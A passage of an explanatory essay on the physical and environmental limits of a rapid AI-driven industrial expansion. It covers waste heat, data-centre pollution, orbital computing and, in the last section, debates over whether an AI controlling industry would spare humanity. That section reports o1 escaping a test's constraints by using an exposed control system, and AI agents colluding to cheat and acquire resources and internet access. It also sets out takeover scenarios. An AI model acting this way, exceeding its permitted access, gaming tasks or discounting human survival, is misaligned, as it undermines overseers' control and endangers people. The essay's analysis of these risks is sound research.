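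Marinoni and colleagues did not compare data centres with other new buildings, such as warehouses, so their figure is poor evidence about waste heat. The Phoenix study is much better evidence, and it found a smaller effect over a far shorter distance.

### Fine particles and nitrogen oxides

Data centres have so far done more harm through air pollution from their power supply. Burning coal, gas or diesel releases fine particles, which reach deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart and lung disease. It also releases nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and form ozone and more fine particles as they drift downwind.

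Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated that American data centres caused 433 early deaths and $6.7 billion of health damage in 2023. They calculated data centres' share of each region's electricity use and assigned them the same share of the pollution from its power stations. They then used COBRA, a government model, to estimate where the pollution went and how many people it made ill. If data centres grow quickly, the estimates for 2028 are 1,262 deaths and $20.9 billion.

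These are model estimates rather than counts of deaths, and the model's emissions data reflect the rules in force in May 2018. The national burden is modest, at 1.3% of the health damage from all fuel burned in American buildings, factories and power stations, but it is unevenly spread. The cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average, and coal plants that help power data centres in Virginia harm people in several West Virginia counties.

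Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates the damage in 2025 at about $25 billion, but 80% of that comes from greenhouse gases. The remaining $5 billion is about $20 per megawatt-hour, compared with $38 in Han and colleagues' estimate. Muller's figure is lower partly because it includes only deaths from fine particles, while Han and colleagues also count asthma and other illnesses, ozone, and backup diesel generators. Muller also uses newer emissions data.

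Han and colleagues' figures imply about 22 deaths a year for each gigawatt of average power. At that rate, a petawatt would cause more than 20 million deaths a year in the United States alone. But an economy running on that much fossil power would use up the known fuel reserves within about a year. Air pollution is therefore most dangerous during the early doublings of an industrial explosion, while new factories and data centres still run on gas and coal.

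### The gas turbines near Memphis

Fast growth already encourages dirtier power. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some companies burn gas on site instead. The best-documented case is Colossus 2, a data centre of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, Tennessee, had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026.

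Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used hourly daytime satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide to compare the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the air at similar places 10 to 20 kilometres away, at the same hours and dates in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From April to July 2026, the extra nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by an amount equal to about half the earlier local level. In data from a second satellite, this was the most unusual increase among 656 American urban locations since 2020.

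There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the pollution, which increased as the company added turbines, spread downwind of them and built up when the wind was weak. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same effect.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, which did not authorise the turbines, and 76% are Black. The nearest official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

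The number of deaths is less certain than the rise in pollution. Qiang and colleagues used the types of turbine and how much they ran to estimate emissions of about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, and from these about 4.4 early deaths. Another model gave 6, and newer data on the effects of particles gave 8.5. None of these figures includes ozone, childhood asthma or the particles that the turbines emit directly. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health economic risks from AI data centers* estimates health damage of $53 million to $99 million a year from a data centre in northern Virginia that also has its own gas turbines, compared with $49 million at Southaven.

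Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust would prevent about 88% of the deaths at Southaven, and 14 of the turbines already had it. On a new turbine used for 30 years, it would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. On a turbine that stays for one year, it would prevent damage worth only 18% of its cost, and Mississippi allowed most of the turbines to stay for about a year. If Mississippi counted only the harm to its own residents, the equipment would not be worth buying even over 30 years.

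Mississippi treated the turbines as mobile equipment that needed no permit, but in April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over 27 of them. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that regulators' emails showed 59 turbines. In October a judge rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to have the case dismissed (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*), but the court has not ruled on whether the company broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, over twice Qiang and colleagues' estimate, as well as 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

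### Mining, chemical and radioactive waste

Mines leave crushed rock that can release arsenic, lead and other poisons into rivers for centuries. Mark Macklin and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 23 million people live on floodplains affected by waste from metal mines. Binder's lightweight solar design would need 880 million tonnes of copper for each petawatt, almost 40 years of present production. Ore typically contains 0.6% copper, so miners would have to dig up and crush nearly 150 billion tonnes of rock to supply that much.

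Machines do not eat or drink, so poisoned rivers would affect them much less than people. Chip factories need much purer water than people do, but they already purify their own supply. The factories also use PFAS, chemicals that hardly break down in nature. The American limit for two of the best-known PFAS in drinking water is 4 parts per trillion. Cities can filter drinking water, but nobody could filter all the water that falls on or flows through farmland.

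Nuclear power would add the risk of radioactive contamination. Producing a petawatt of nuclear heat would take about 440,000 reactors, roughly a thousand times as many as the world has today. Reactors have caused two very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, 440,000 reactors would cause about 44 such accidents a year. Newer designs should be much safer, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But machines that could keep working on contaminated land would have less reason than people to pay for the extra safety.

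### Greenhouse gases and oxygen

Carbon dioxide harms people by changing the climate and has almost no direct effect on machines. Generating electricity for the world's data centres released about 182 million tonnes of it in 2024, according to an IEA estimate in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. This is about 0.5% of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would release roughly 3.7 to 7.1 trillion tonnes and warm the planet by another 1.6 to 3 kelvin, so people could tolerate less additional warming from waste heat later.

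Burning fuel also uses up oxygen, but too little to endanger anyone's breathing. The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms and is 23% oxygen by weight, so it holds 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. Fossil fuels release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Burning them takes about 1.4 molecules of oxygen for each atom of carbon, because the hydrogen in the fuel burns too. That comes to about 4 × 10¹³ kilograms of oxygen a year. The time needed to use up a tenth of the oxygen is therefore

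0.1 × (1.2 × 10¹⁸)/(4 × 10¹³) = 3,000 years

At a thousand times today's rate it would take three years, but known fossil fuel reserves would run out in 5 to 10 weeks, after using only 0.3 to 0.6% of the oxygen. Burning every deposit that geologists think exists, including those too expensive to extract today, would use about 3 to 5%.

Losing even a tenth of the oxygen in the air would be harmless to most people. It would be like moving from the coast to a town 900 metres above sea level. Some people live permanently at 5,000 metres, where each breath contains about half as much oxygen as at sea level.

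Machines might benefit from less oxygen in the air, since iron would rust more slowly, but industry has no easy way to remove oxygen. Rusting iron absorbs it, but most iron ore is already oxidised, so smelting the ore frees as much oxygen as the metal later takes up. Even if industry killed all the plants on Earth, the decay of plants and soil would use less than 1% of the oxygen in the air, and people would starve long before they had trouble breathing.

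## Could the heat limit be raised or avoided?

Engineering could raise the heat limit enough to allow a few more doublings of energy use, but an industry that kept growing on Earth would still reach the limit. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear power, but they take up land. Removing the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air would offset about 1.4 petawatts of waste heat. Blocking part of the Sun's light would offset more, but it would harm crops.

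Moving industry into space is the only option that could let energy use grow for decades without overheating the planet. But it would probably come too late to protect people unless somebody also limited growth on the ground, because nearly all industry is already on Earth.

### How much heat solar panels add

A solar panel heats the planet only if it is darker than whatever it covers. Suppose that Earth reflects a share A of sunlight and that panels reflect a smaller share Aₛ. Balbi and Lingam show that panels collecting a power P then add heat at the rate

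Qₛ = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

If A is 0.3 and the panels are perfectly black, the added heat is 30% of the power collected. If the panels reflect 10% of the light, it is 22%.

This is a minimum, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because the formula treats all the sunlight a panel absorbs as useful power. Ordinary panels turn only about 20% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity. For each watt of electricity, a panel with efficiency η adds (A_g − Aₛ)/η watts of heat, where A_g is the share of light the surface reflected before the panel covered it and Aₛ is the share the panel reflects. The table gives rough values for panels that reflect 10% of the light and convert 20%. The true effects are somewhat smaller, because air and clouds stop some of the reflected light from reaching space.

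| Surface covered | Share of light reflected | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 6% | −0.2 W (slight cooling) |
| Forest | 15% | 0.25 W |
| Cropland | 20% | 0.5 W |
| Bright desert | 40% | 1.5 W |

A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so solar power adds less heat for the same output everywhere. But panels add the most heat in deserts, which machines could use without taking farmland. Covering all deserts with panels could warm the planet by up to about 1.7 kelvin. Panels at sea would add almost no heat. Balbi and Lingam also warn that solar farms can warm or cool the region around them, so the effects of covering whole continents are hard to predict.

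The supply of sunlight sets a limit too. Perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels over the whole planet would collect 340 watts per square metre, or about 173 petawatts. Earth would reflect nothing and have to radiate all of that energy, which is far more than a moist atmosphere can, so a runaway greenhouse would follow. Real panels could not collect all the sunlight, because clouds and air reflect most of the sunlight Earth reflects before it gets to the ground. Only about 94 petawatts reaches the surface. Ordinary panels covering all land and sea would turn that into about 19 petawatts of electricity.

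Solar farms producing 10 to 20 watts per square metre could supply 1.5 to 3 petawatts if they covered all land, including cities and ice, and would warm the planet by perhaps 1 to 3 kelvin. An economy that relied on these farms would therefore run out of land before it caused 6 kelvin of warming, and people would face a land shortage rather than deadly heat.

### Removing greenhouse gases

Removing all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air would let industry release 2.7 watts per square metre of waste heat without net warming. That is about 1.4 petawatts, or 70 times present energy use.

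This would gain a fast-growing economy little time. With those gases in the air, energy use of 2.3 petawatts would eventually bring total warming to 6 kelvin. Without them, it would take 3.7 petawatts, about 0.7 doublings more, or about eight months at one doubling a year.

A large machine economy would probably have enough energy to remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air. The air holds roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did before industry, and existing capture machines use about 7 billion joules per tonne. Removing the excess would take about 8 × 10²¹ joules, which a petawatt economy uses in three months. The oceans and soils would release some of the carbon they have absorbed, so the energy needed might be twice as large. People would lose little and the seas would become less acidic, which makes this the most attractive of the Earth-based options.

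Lowering carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million to the ice-age level of 180 would make room for another 1.2 petawatts of waste heat. But most crops absorb carbon by a process that works badly at such low levels. A 2010 review of experiments by Laci Gerhart and Joy Ward found that plants of this type grew only about half as much at ice-age levels as at modern ones.

### Blocking sunlight

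Waste heat of 20 watts per square metre, or about 10 petawatts, equals 8.4% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Blocking 8.4% of sunlight would therefore keep the average temperature about where it was.

In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed shading the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft between it and the Sun. The cloud would block 1.8% of sunlight and weigh 20 million tonnes. Blocking 8.4% with the same design would take over 90 million tonnes. It would be cheaper to spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, where they form a haze like the one from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption, which cooled the planet by about half a degree. But in larger amounts the particles clump together and fall sooner, so each extra tonne cools less. A haze probably could not offset as much as 20 watts per square metre.

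Shading the Earth to offset industrial heat would also reduce the sunlight people need to grow food. Jonathan Proctor and colleagues studied how volcanic haze from the El Chichón and Pinatubo eruptions affected harvests. In 2018 they reported that the loss of direct light lowered yields of maize, soy, rice and wheat. They projected that by mid-century, the harm from dimmer light would roughly cancel the benefit of cooler air. Their study covered shading much weaker than 8%.

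A shade in space could in principle avoid most of this loss. Plants use visible light, and about half of the Sun's energy arrives as infrared. A filter that blocked a sixth of the infrared and let visible light through would reduce the heat by about as much. Nobody has built even a small prototype.

Factories would heat the regions around them, while the shade would dim the whole planet. The average temperature could therefore stay the same while industrial regions became too hot to live in and distant farming regions became colder and darker.

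The shade would also have to be maintained, because sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. If they were not replaced while the machines kept running, nearly the full 20 watts per square metre would return, which could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2 kelvin in the first year. Even blocking all the sunlight would offset only 121 petawatts of waste heat, and nothing would grow outdoors. That is five doublings above 3.7 petawatts, the level at which waste heat alone would eventually cause 6 kelvin of warming.

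### Sending heat straight to space

Most research on radiating heat straight to space is about cooling buildings. In 2014 Aaswath Raman and colleagues at Stanford University built a coated mirror that reflected 97% of sunlight and radiated mainly at wavelengths that water vapour hardly absorbs. On a clear day in full sun, it stayed about 5 degrees cooler than the surrounding air without using power.

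Jeremy Munday calculated in 2019 that such surfaces might remove about 100 watts per square metre, and that covering 1 to 2% of the Earth with them would end the present energy imbalance. At that rate, offsetting a petawatt of waste heat would take 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Canada, and offsetting 10 petawatts would take two-thirds of all land. The surfaces would work least well in a hot, humid climate, because water vapour would block more of the wavelengths they use.

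A hot radiator could be far smaller. A surface at 1,000 kelvin radiates more than 120 times as much as one at 300, and engineers might design it to glow mainly at wavelengths that pass through the air. The difficulty is that most waste heat is lukewarm. Pumping an amount of heat Q from a computer at 350 kelvin up to 1,000 takes work of at least

W = Q(1,000 − 350)/350 = 1.9Q

The radiator then has to get rid of 2.9Q. At least 65% of its radiation would have to escape to space, or the planet would end up hotter than if the computer had released its heat into the air. Real pumps need more work than this minimum, and clouds would sometimes block the radiation entirely. Power stations could avoid the pumping by releasing their waste heat at a high temperature, but they would then turn much less of their fuel into electricity. It would also be hard to collect the heat from millions of scattered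 vehicles, robots and motors. Hot radiators seem plausible for a few large plants in dry deserts but unlikely to work for a whole economy.

### More efficient machines

If every machine did its work with a tenth of the energy, the economy could grow tenfold before its waste heat returned to the original level. That is 3.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach the heat limit 3.3 years later, and one that grew 2% a year would reach it 116 years later. Balbi and Lingam, whose scenarios run for centuries, say that a tenfold cut in waste heat would not change their overall conclusions.

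Computing has the most room for improvement. Zhu and Zhu point out that one advanced AI chip can use more than 1,000 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Closing that gap would allow between five and six doublings. Heavy industry has much less room. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes at least 6 kilowatt-hours and modern smelters use about 14, so perfect smelters would allow little more than one doubling.

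Zhu and Zhu expect people to use the energy that AI saves elsewhere in the economy for further growth, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and people used more of it. Zhu and Zhu describe several possible futures. In one, society leaves much of the saved energy unused and total heat falls. In another, AI expands until heat release is just below what Earth can tolerate. They reject stopping growth altogether. The rest of the economy uses at most 20 terawatts, so savings there could not offset the heat from a machine economy that used a petawatt.

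Efficiency would help much more if governments capped energy use. Under a cap of one petawatt, better chips would let computing keep growing, perhaps by a factor of millions, with no extra heat. The machines' owners would then lose less under a cap and might be more willing to accept it.

### The room beyond Earth

In its introduction to an interview with Carl Shulman, 80,000 Hours described waste heat as the physical limit on Earth that is hardest to engineer around. Shulman himself made the narrower claim that nuclear plants could supply an enormous amount of energy, but that heat would stop people from building more of them.

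He estimates that there is about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to release heat beyond Earth as on it. This is roughly the ratio of the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, to the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that Earth intercepts. A factor of 2 billion is 31 doublings, many more than any option on Earth could provide, but an economy that doubled every year would still use them up in 31 years.

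How much heat Earth avoids by moving industry into space depends on what that industry sends back. Computers in space could return scientific results or software by radio or laser, adding almost no heat. Power beamed down from orbit would all become heat on Earth, as nuclear power does, and so would any energy lost in the air and at the receiver. Balbi and Lingam note that mirrors directing extra sunlight to the ground would also add heat. Goods fall between these cases. Cargo from the Moon would arrive with about 60 million joules of energy per kilogram, most of which would become heat in the atmosphere. Importing a tonne a year for every person alive would add about 15 terawatts, less than the world's present energy use.

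### Cooling machines in a vacuum

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. A black surface at 300 kelvin radiates

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 459 watts per square metre

A gigawatt of computers would therefore need about 1.1 square kilometres of flat panel radiating from both sides. In low orbit, infrared radiation from the Earth would add about 60 watts per square metre of heat to each side of an upright panel, which raises the area to 1.25 square kilometres. Hotter radiators can be smaller, and at 350 kelvin, which many chips can tolerate, 0.6 to 0.7 square kilometres would be enough. Solar panels with 30% efficiency would need a larger area, about 2.5 square kilometres, to supply the gigawatt.

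Cooling is thus possible, though size and weight limit it. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes one way to save weight, by building the solar cells, computers and radiators into the same panels.

Zhu and Zhu think computing in space would create a "thermal quarantine zone" that protects Earth from the heat, but the protection is poor in low orbit. Earth fills much of the view from an altitude of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, so it would intercept about a fifth to a quarter of the radiation from an upright panel. Solar panels with 30% efficiency absorb about three watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity, and all of that energy eventually leaves the satellite as heat. Earth would receive 0.6 to 0.8 watts for each watt of electricity, slightly more than if panels on cropland generated the same electricity.

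Earth would intercept some of the heat radiated by machines in orbit. This would not matter for the data centres that companies now plan, but it would for machines using a petawatt. Designers could give the side facing Earth a shiny coating that radiates little heat, though the other side would then need larger radiators. They could also put the machines farther away. At the Moon's distance, Earth would intercept less than 0.01% of the heat.

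### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Several companies have begun work on computing in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and ran a language model on it a month later, according to The Next Web. The company planned a 200-kilowatt satellite next.

Google's Project Suncatcher would put the company's AI chips on satellites that exchange data by laser. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre. They expect that launching a kilogram to low orbit may cost $200 or less by the mid-2030s.

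SpaceX has the largest plan, a constellation called Starmind. The American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step towards a civilisation that could "harness the Sun's full power" when it asked for comments on the application. In its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX based its case on plentiful solar energy and cooling by radiation. The FCC approved up to a million satellites on 25 November 2026. According to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026), they would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres.

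Hardware for computing in space is on the way. Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that Nvidia and SpaceX have redesigned Nvidia's latest computing platform for space. Each unit combines 72 AI chips with 32 ordinary processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026).

Launching enough data centres into orbit to avoid the heat limit would be difficult. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet at most. The company wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, nearly twice what all the world's data centres now use on average, and says in its share prospectus that this would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship,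 SpaceX's largest rocket, which has reached orbit only twice. The licence for the plan requires only one working satellite by November 2033. Canales used to work for Viasat, which asked the FCC to reject the plan, but these figures are easy to check.

SpaceX has assumed that its satellites would provide about 100 kilowatts per tonne. If each rocket carried 100 tonnes, 145 launches would add only about 1.5 gigawatts a year.

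Cost is more disputed. According to Scientific American, SpaceX told the FCC that space would become the cheapest place for AI computing within a few years. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put orbital computing at about one and a half to more than three times the cost of computing on the ground. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable.

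Launch prices explain much of the disagreement. At 100 kilowatts per tonne and $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of capacity costs $2,000, or $400 a year if the satellite lasts five years. A kilowatt of electricity on the ground costs about $350 a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. At $1,500 per kilogram, close to the list price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket, the same launch costs $3,000 a year. The satellite itself costs extra in both cases, and repairs are difficult. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that data centres on Earth rely on human maintenance, which satellites would not have.

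Rockets release heat and pollution on Earth too. Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbital data centre must run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases 5 × 10¹³ joules. A 100-tonne data centre running on 10 megawatts would use that much energy in about two months, so launch heat is a weak objection.

Pollution from satellites that burn up at the end of their lives is a better reason for concern. Replacing 100 gigawatts of satellites a year would put about a million tonnes of material into the upper atmosphere, far more than meteoroids do. The FCC approved Starmind without an environmental review.

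### Whether the move would come in time

Rockets from Earth could not carry a petawatt economy into space. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the equipment would weigh 10 billion tonnes. Launching it within a year would take about three Starships every second, and fuelling them with methane would use roughly three-quarters of the world's known gas reserves. Most of the machines would have to be made in space, using material from the Moon or asteroids. Lifting material off the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to lift it off Earth.

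Shulman thinks self-copying robots could do this quickly. A population that doubles 12 times in a year grows about 4,000-fold, so a country with a year's lead in robotics might occupy the Moon and the asteroids before its rivals arrived. However, robots that could copy themselves that fast in space could presumably do so on Earth too, where they would start with mines, roads, spare parts and a 20-terawatt economy.

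If the first factories in space used one gigawatt, industry on Earth would have a head start of more than 14 doublings. If both doubled every year, after seven and a half years energy use on Earth would reach 3.7 petawatts, enough for waste heat alone to eventually cause 6 kelvin of warming. Industry in space would still be using less than 0.2 terawatts. To catch up by then, it would have to double every four months from the start.

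The heat would also give the owners of machines on Earth little reason to leave, because most of the harm would fall on other people. But a solar-powered economy that was running out of land might expand into space before the heat became dangerous. A panel in constant sunlight in space receives more than five times as much light as one in a sunny desert, and it needs no farmland or local planning permission. Nuclear-powered industry would be under much less pressure to move because it needs much less land.

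Even a fast-growing industry in space would not cool the Earth if factories on the ground kept growing too. Its main value for people would be to make a limit on Earth easier to accept, since growth could continue elsewhere. Suppose governments capped energy use on Earth at one petawatt, and industry in space started today at one gigawatt. If both doubled every year, Earth would reach the cap in under six years and space would reach one petawatt in about 20. Whoever controlled the machines would have to accept roughly 14 years of slower growth, or build a much larger industry in space before Earth reached its limit.

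## Would whoever controls the machines keep Earth livable?

An AI that controlled all of industry could keep Earth livable by giving up very little compared with what it could eventually build in space. Researchers disagree about whether it would care enough about people to give up even that much. Rival AIs or states would sacrifice far more by holding back, because each would risk falling behind the other. If people stay in control, they could limit heat, land use and pollution by law. Limits set today would hardly constrain anyone, but governments would have to agree on them within a few years of the start of an industrial explosion.

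### How people could die as a side effect

The argument that an AI would ruin Earth for people assumes that an AI with effective control of the world wants industry to grow fast, that fast growth on Earth ruins the human habitat, and that the AI does not care enough about people to accept a delay for their sake. If all three are true, most or all people die even though the AI has nothing against them.

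*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) defends a version of this argument against people who expect an indifferent AI to leave Earth alone and mine asteroids instead. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He replies that an AI could use both Earth and the asteroids. Living things contain energy, so an AI would gain from burning them whenever they held more energy than it took to collect them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

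Soares says from memory, without having checked, that burning the living matter on a square metre of Earth releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day. That is about right for land. All living matter holds roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to run a petawatt economy for eight months. That energy would be useful to anyone trying to expand quickly, but almost worthless to anyone planning for millions of years.

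Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which compares people's position to that of orangutans. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their point is that most people wish orangutans well but destroy their forests for the land. The comparison fits only partly, since killing was probably a major cause of the orangutans' decline on Borneo.

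An online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes Earth for its resources. *The Problem*, an essay that MIRI published in August 2025, also warns that waste products and heat from huge engineering projects could, as a side effect, make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

Waste heat alone would probably take more than six months to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 8 kelvin. Doing so within six months would take an average of about 73 petawatts, almost 3,700 times the world's present energy use. Even if nuclear-powered industry doubled every 16 days, the shortest doubling time Binder estimated, that much heat would take about eight months to build up from today's level. Land near the machines would become deadly sooner, and poisonous waste could act faster than heat.

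Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that such scenarios pay too little attention to the physical world. One example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. This is a good reason to doubt the date but less reason to doubt the danger, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the 6-kelvin level in under a decade.

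Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied beneath Soares's essay that rapid industry is much more likely to ruin the climate than a Dyson sphere is to freeze the planet. Warming would also come first as energy use grows, because energy use would have to double only seven and a half to nine times to warm Earth by 6 kelvin, but about 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output.

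### Why an AI might want industry to grow

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a company would consider an AI content with one solar panel in the woods a failure and build a more ambitious one. Companies want AI that can solve hard problems such as curing cancer, and he argues that training it to do so also makes it persistent.

He gives the example of a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and read a hidden file, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that displayed the file. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a larger case from the summer of 2026, in which groups of OpenAI's agents worked together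 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

These cases are good evidence that AI agents will gather resources their developers never meant them to have, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want industry to grow without limit.

Rapid industrial growth would not require every AI to want it, however. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt points out that if several AIs shared power, some could expand industry quickly unless the others stopped them. Competition would also favour the AIs that expanded.

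All of this assumes that an AI could take control. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats that as an open question, along with how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intend. The probabilities below therefore apply only if a takeover happens, unless stated otherwise.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

Christiano accepts that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. But he guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay growth by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

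A month matters so little because nearly all the resources an AI could ever use are in other galaxies. The universe is expanding, so a spacecraft leaving now could never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away, even at close to the speed of light. Each year of delay brings that boundary about one light year closer. The volume inside it depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about

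3/(16 × 10⁹) ≈ 1/(5 × 10⁹)

or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay costs about one part in 60 billion. An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share, because the Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years.

The energy available on Earth is also a small part of the total an AI could use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and about a further billionfold using solar power in space. An AI that left Earth alone would give up roughly a billionth of that potential production.

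Greenblatt distinguishes between saving people and keeping Earth livable. An AI could build shelters and move everyone into them before letting the oceans boil, which he thinks would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. Keeping Earth livable would delay it longer, because more of the growth would have to happen in space. In the comments on his post, he estimates that delay at under three years and probably under one.

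His estimate seems to assume very fast growth. If industry in space started today from one gigawatt, it would be about 14 doublings behind industry on Earth. If industry on Earth had to stop growing at one petawatt, industry in space would take 14 weeks to catch up at one doubling a week, but 14 years at one doubling a year. Launching more equipment at the start would shorten the delay. Even a 14-year delay would lose only about three billionths of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so it would matter little to a patient AI.

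An AI is therefore more likely to keep people alive than to keep Earth livable. Running shelters could take only a small share of a petawatt economy's power, since growing everyone's food from electricity would use about 1% of it. An AI with only a slight interest in people might choose shelters and let the rest of the planet become too hot for them.

### Whether an AI would pay even a small cost

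Even if an AI could keep Earth livable with little loss of energy, it would do so only if it had some reason to. Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI with a Dyson sphere would give up that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Keeping human bodies alive would take even less, about 800 gigawatts, or roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky compares leaving the gap to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse unless he wanted what the money was for.

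People probably could not earn enough from their work to buy the sunlight either. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that the stronger side could still gain more by taking the weaker side's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

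Yudkowsky uses the comparison to answer the claim that an AI would leave Earth alone because space is so large. He argues separately that an AI would be completely indifferent to people, which the comparison does not show. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason at all to keep people alive would let them die. They therefore disagree mostly about how likely this indifference is.

Christiano thinks it is fairly unlikely that an AI would refuse to spend even a trillionth of its resources on keeping Earth livable. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that on many minor causes, such as respecting gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so it could easily care slightly about the civilisation that created it, although it might also slightly prefer to harm people.

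Soares thinks that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it all the right values. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, adds that most kinds of slight concern would not give people a future they would want. An AI might store people as digital copies, or alter them to suit its taste, much as human conservationists might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. But people would survive in some of these cases, so the argument casts more doubt on a good future than on human survival.

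A reader of Greenblatt's post raised a different problem, which is that an AI might slightly prefer that people survive but always find something it would rather do with a galaxy. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt replied that he means a kind of concern that would lead an AI to give up a small fraction of its resources, no matter how much it could do with that fraction. He thinks most people have some such concern, since even those who try to do the most good overall probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics doubt that training would produce such concern in an AI. Nobody can yet measure whether an AI would keep this preference after gaining control, so the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence.

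### How Greenblatt reaches his estimates

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he gives numbers for most steps. He estimates an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or it might expect something in return. For example, aliens it met later might reward it for sparing people. It might also cooperate with distant civilisations it could never contact, if it could predict that they would reward such behaviour. Philosophers call this acausal trade.

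He then gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves people about a 70% chance of surviving the industrial expansion. But there is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. That lowers the 20% to 15%, and the chance of survival becomes

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

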